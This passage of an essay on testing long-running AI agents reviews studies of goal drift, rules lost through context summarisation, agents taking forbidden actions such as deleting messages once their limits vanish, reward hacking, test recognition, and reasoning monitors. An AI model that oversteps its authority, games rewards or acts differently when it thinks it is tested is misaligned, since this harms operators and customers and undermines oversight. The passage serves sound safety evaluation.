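To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. The agents drifted much less, so the length of the history wasn't the main problem. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their history, as they do in the running-sum experiment. But an agent that copies gibberish can't call its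 trading tools, and the researchers scored a failure to invest as drift. The higher drift scores may therefore reflect lost competence as much as a changed goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, scoring each quarter as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

The score is 0 if all the money fits the goal and 1 if none does. When the models began with an empty history and the goal of making a profit, they showed almost no drift over 30 quarters, despite messages urging them to care about emissions. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

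A developer who tested only from a clean start would have passed all the newer models. But the takeover test used only one drifted run, and the effect varied greatly when the researchers moved to a simulated emergency room, so its size in other tasks is unknown.

Agents can also stop following rules that are still in their history. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet included a required incident number in every reply. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same difference between prohibitions and requirements, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. A model may obey a ban on unapproved payments more reliably than a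 ban on bullet points, but a shop still shouldn't assume that an agent obeys its prohibitions just because it fills in every required field.

Sometimes the harness removes a rule from the model's context when it summarises the history. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then routine work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After summarisation, the models broke 30% of the rules, compared with 47% when they had never received any. In a larger set of runs, they broke 38% of the rules that the summary had dropped and none that it had kept.

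The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones lost fewer rules. The models broke local rules, such as a spending limit, most often, because they tend to refuse plainly dangerous requests even without a rule. When the harness put the rule back after each summary, violations fell to zero. A test can detect this fault only if it runs long enough to include a summary.

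### Lost competence and unwanted competence

An agent in an unfamiliar state may become incompetent, for example by misreading pages, repeating itself or calling the wrong tool. Or it may stay competent but do something its operator doesn't want. Ordinary tests are better at catching incompetence because it lowers the success rate, whereas competent but unwanted behaviour may leave the rate unchanged or even raise it.

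In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured obedience separately from competence. They gave five models legitimate office and technical jobs in a simulation, such as sorting a mailbox. In some runs, the summary of the agent's history kept the task but left out the limits on the agent's authority. In some runs, a forbidden action, such as deleting messages, became available partway through. When both happened, the agents took a forbidden action in 55% of runs across six kinds of work and in 62% across ten others, although they always had a permitted way to finish the job. With the limits restored, the rate was 0%, even though the forbidden action was still available.

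These agents kept their task and skills and lost only the rule. That is a fault in the harness more than in the model's aims, because nothing the agent could see forbade the action. Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in real use.

Restoring the missing information helps show why an agent broke a rule. If the violations stop, the agent lacked the rule. If it still breaks a rule it can see and is able to follow, it may be pursuing something else. Calculator hacking fits the second case, because OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a reward without doing what its developers intended.

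A drift score alone doesn't show whether a model has the wrong goal or is pursuing the right one badly, since both raise the score. When Arike and colleagues had the models state their goals, GPT-4o mini usually named one that didn't match its instructions. In the tests by Menon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually seemed to recognise the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. A model's stated goal is also weak evidence, because it may not match what drives its actions.

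### From a passed test to a safe deployment

Suppose the refund agent completes 3,000 varied test refunds without a wrong payment. To conclude that it can safely handle payments on its own, the shop has to accept all of these premises:

1. The model and harness in use are the ones it tested.
2. The test produced the kinds of state that real use will produce, in similar proportions.
3. The number of runs was large enough to rule out an unacceptable failure rate.
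4. The grading would have caught any serious harm.
5. The agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use.
6. The customers, websites and tools will stay much the same for as long as the shop relies on the result.
7. The shop can tolerate the failures that remain possible.

The shop can establish some of these premises directly. It can freeze the agent's version. By the rule of three, its 3,000 clean runs also show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Others become false during normal business, for instance when a developer updates the payment tool.

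It is harder to establish whether an agent behaves the same in a test as in real use. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, but almost 100% of the material in some conventional benchmarks. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act differently in it, but a good result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

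The best argument for relying on behavioural tests is that no single test has to be enough by itself. After wide testing, the shop can release the agent in stages, with a clerk approving each of the first 3,000 real payments. Those refunds involve real customers, pages and tools, so the shop doesn't have to guess what deployment will look like. A fault that affects one refund in 1,000 would very probably occur during this stage. The shop can then let the agent pay refunds of up to £100 by itself and have another program monitor the payments. If the monitor stops nine out of ten wrong payments, the same fault would cost at most about £10 per 1,000 refunds. After any change to the website, tools, harness or model, the shop repeats its tests and brings back the clerk. Employers come to trust new staff in much the same way, without knowing their thoughts.

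This argument is strong for work that is frequent, easy to check and limited in cost. It depends on the monitor catching mistakes that the tests missed, such as a 64p payment with the status "processed". The model that Zhao and colleagues used as a monitor caught few failures in time.

Relying on behavioural tests is hardest to justify when a single failure would be intolerable. If an agent could delete a company's only copy of its records, the first sign of the fault in a staged release might be the loss itself. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the company's systems would probably change before it finished them. Copies of an agent also share the same faults, so one unannounced change could make thousands of them fail on the same day.

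For any finite set of tests, two policies can behave identically in all of them and differently elsewhere, so the results can't distinguish between them. Any inference from experience has this limit, and it matters little for an agent that is merely clumsy, because its mistakes will probably show up in the tests. It matters more if the agent can recognise a test, or if a harmful action becomes possible only after release. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents took a forbidden action in more than half of runs once it was available and they had lost the rule against it. A test without that action would have given the same agents a perfect record. The experiment also supports limiting agents' permissions, because an agent can't take an action that its software doesn't allow.

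The behavioural case seems good enough for an agent that issues capped refunds. It is not enough for one with wide access and the power to do irreversible damage, and more test runs of the same kind won't make it enough.

Evidence about how a model reaches its decisions could narrow that gap. Developers can already read the reasoning that many models write before acting, and OpenAI searches it for signs that a model thinks it is in a test. OpenAI warns that this will stop working if models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Studying the activity inside the network might show whether the refund agent treats the shop's test site and its real site alike, or whether a rule from 2,000 steps earlier still affects its choices. Such findings would give the shop a reason to expect similar behaviour in untested states, instead of having to assume it. But researchers would have to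 check any such method on a sample of states, and it might fail in unfamiliar ones, as the agent does. Studying the model also couldn't reveal that a developer is about to switch the payment tool from pounds to pence.
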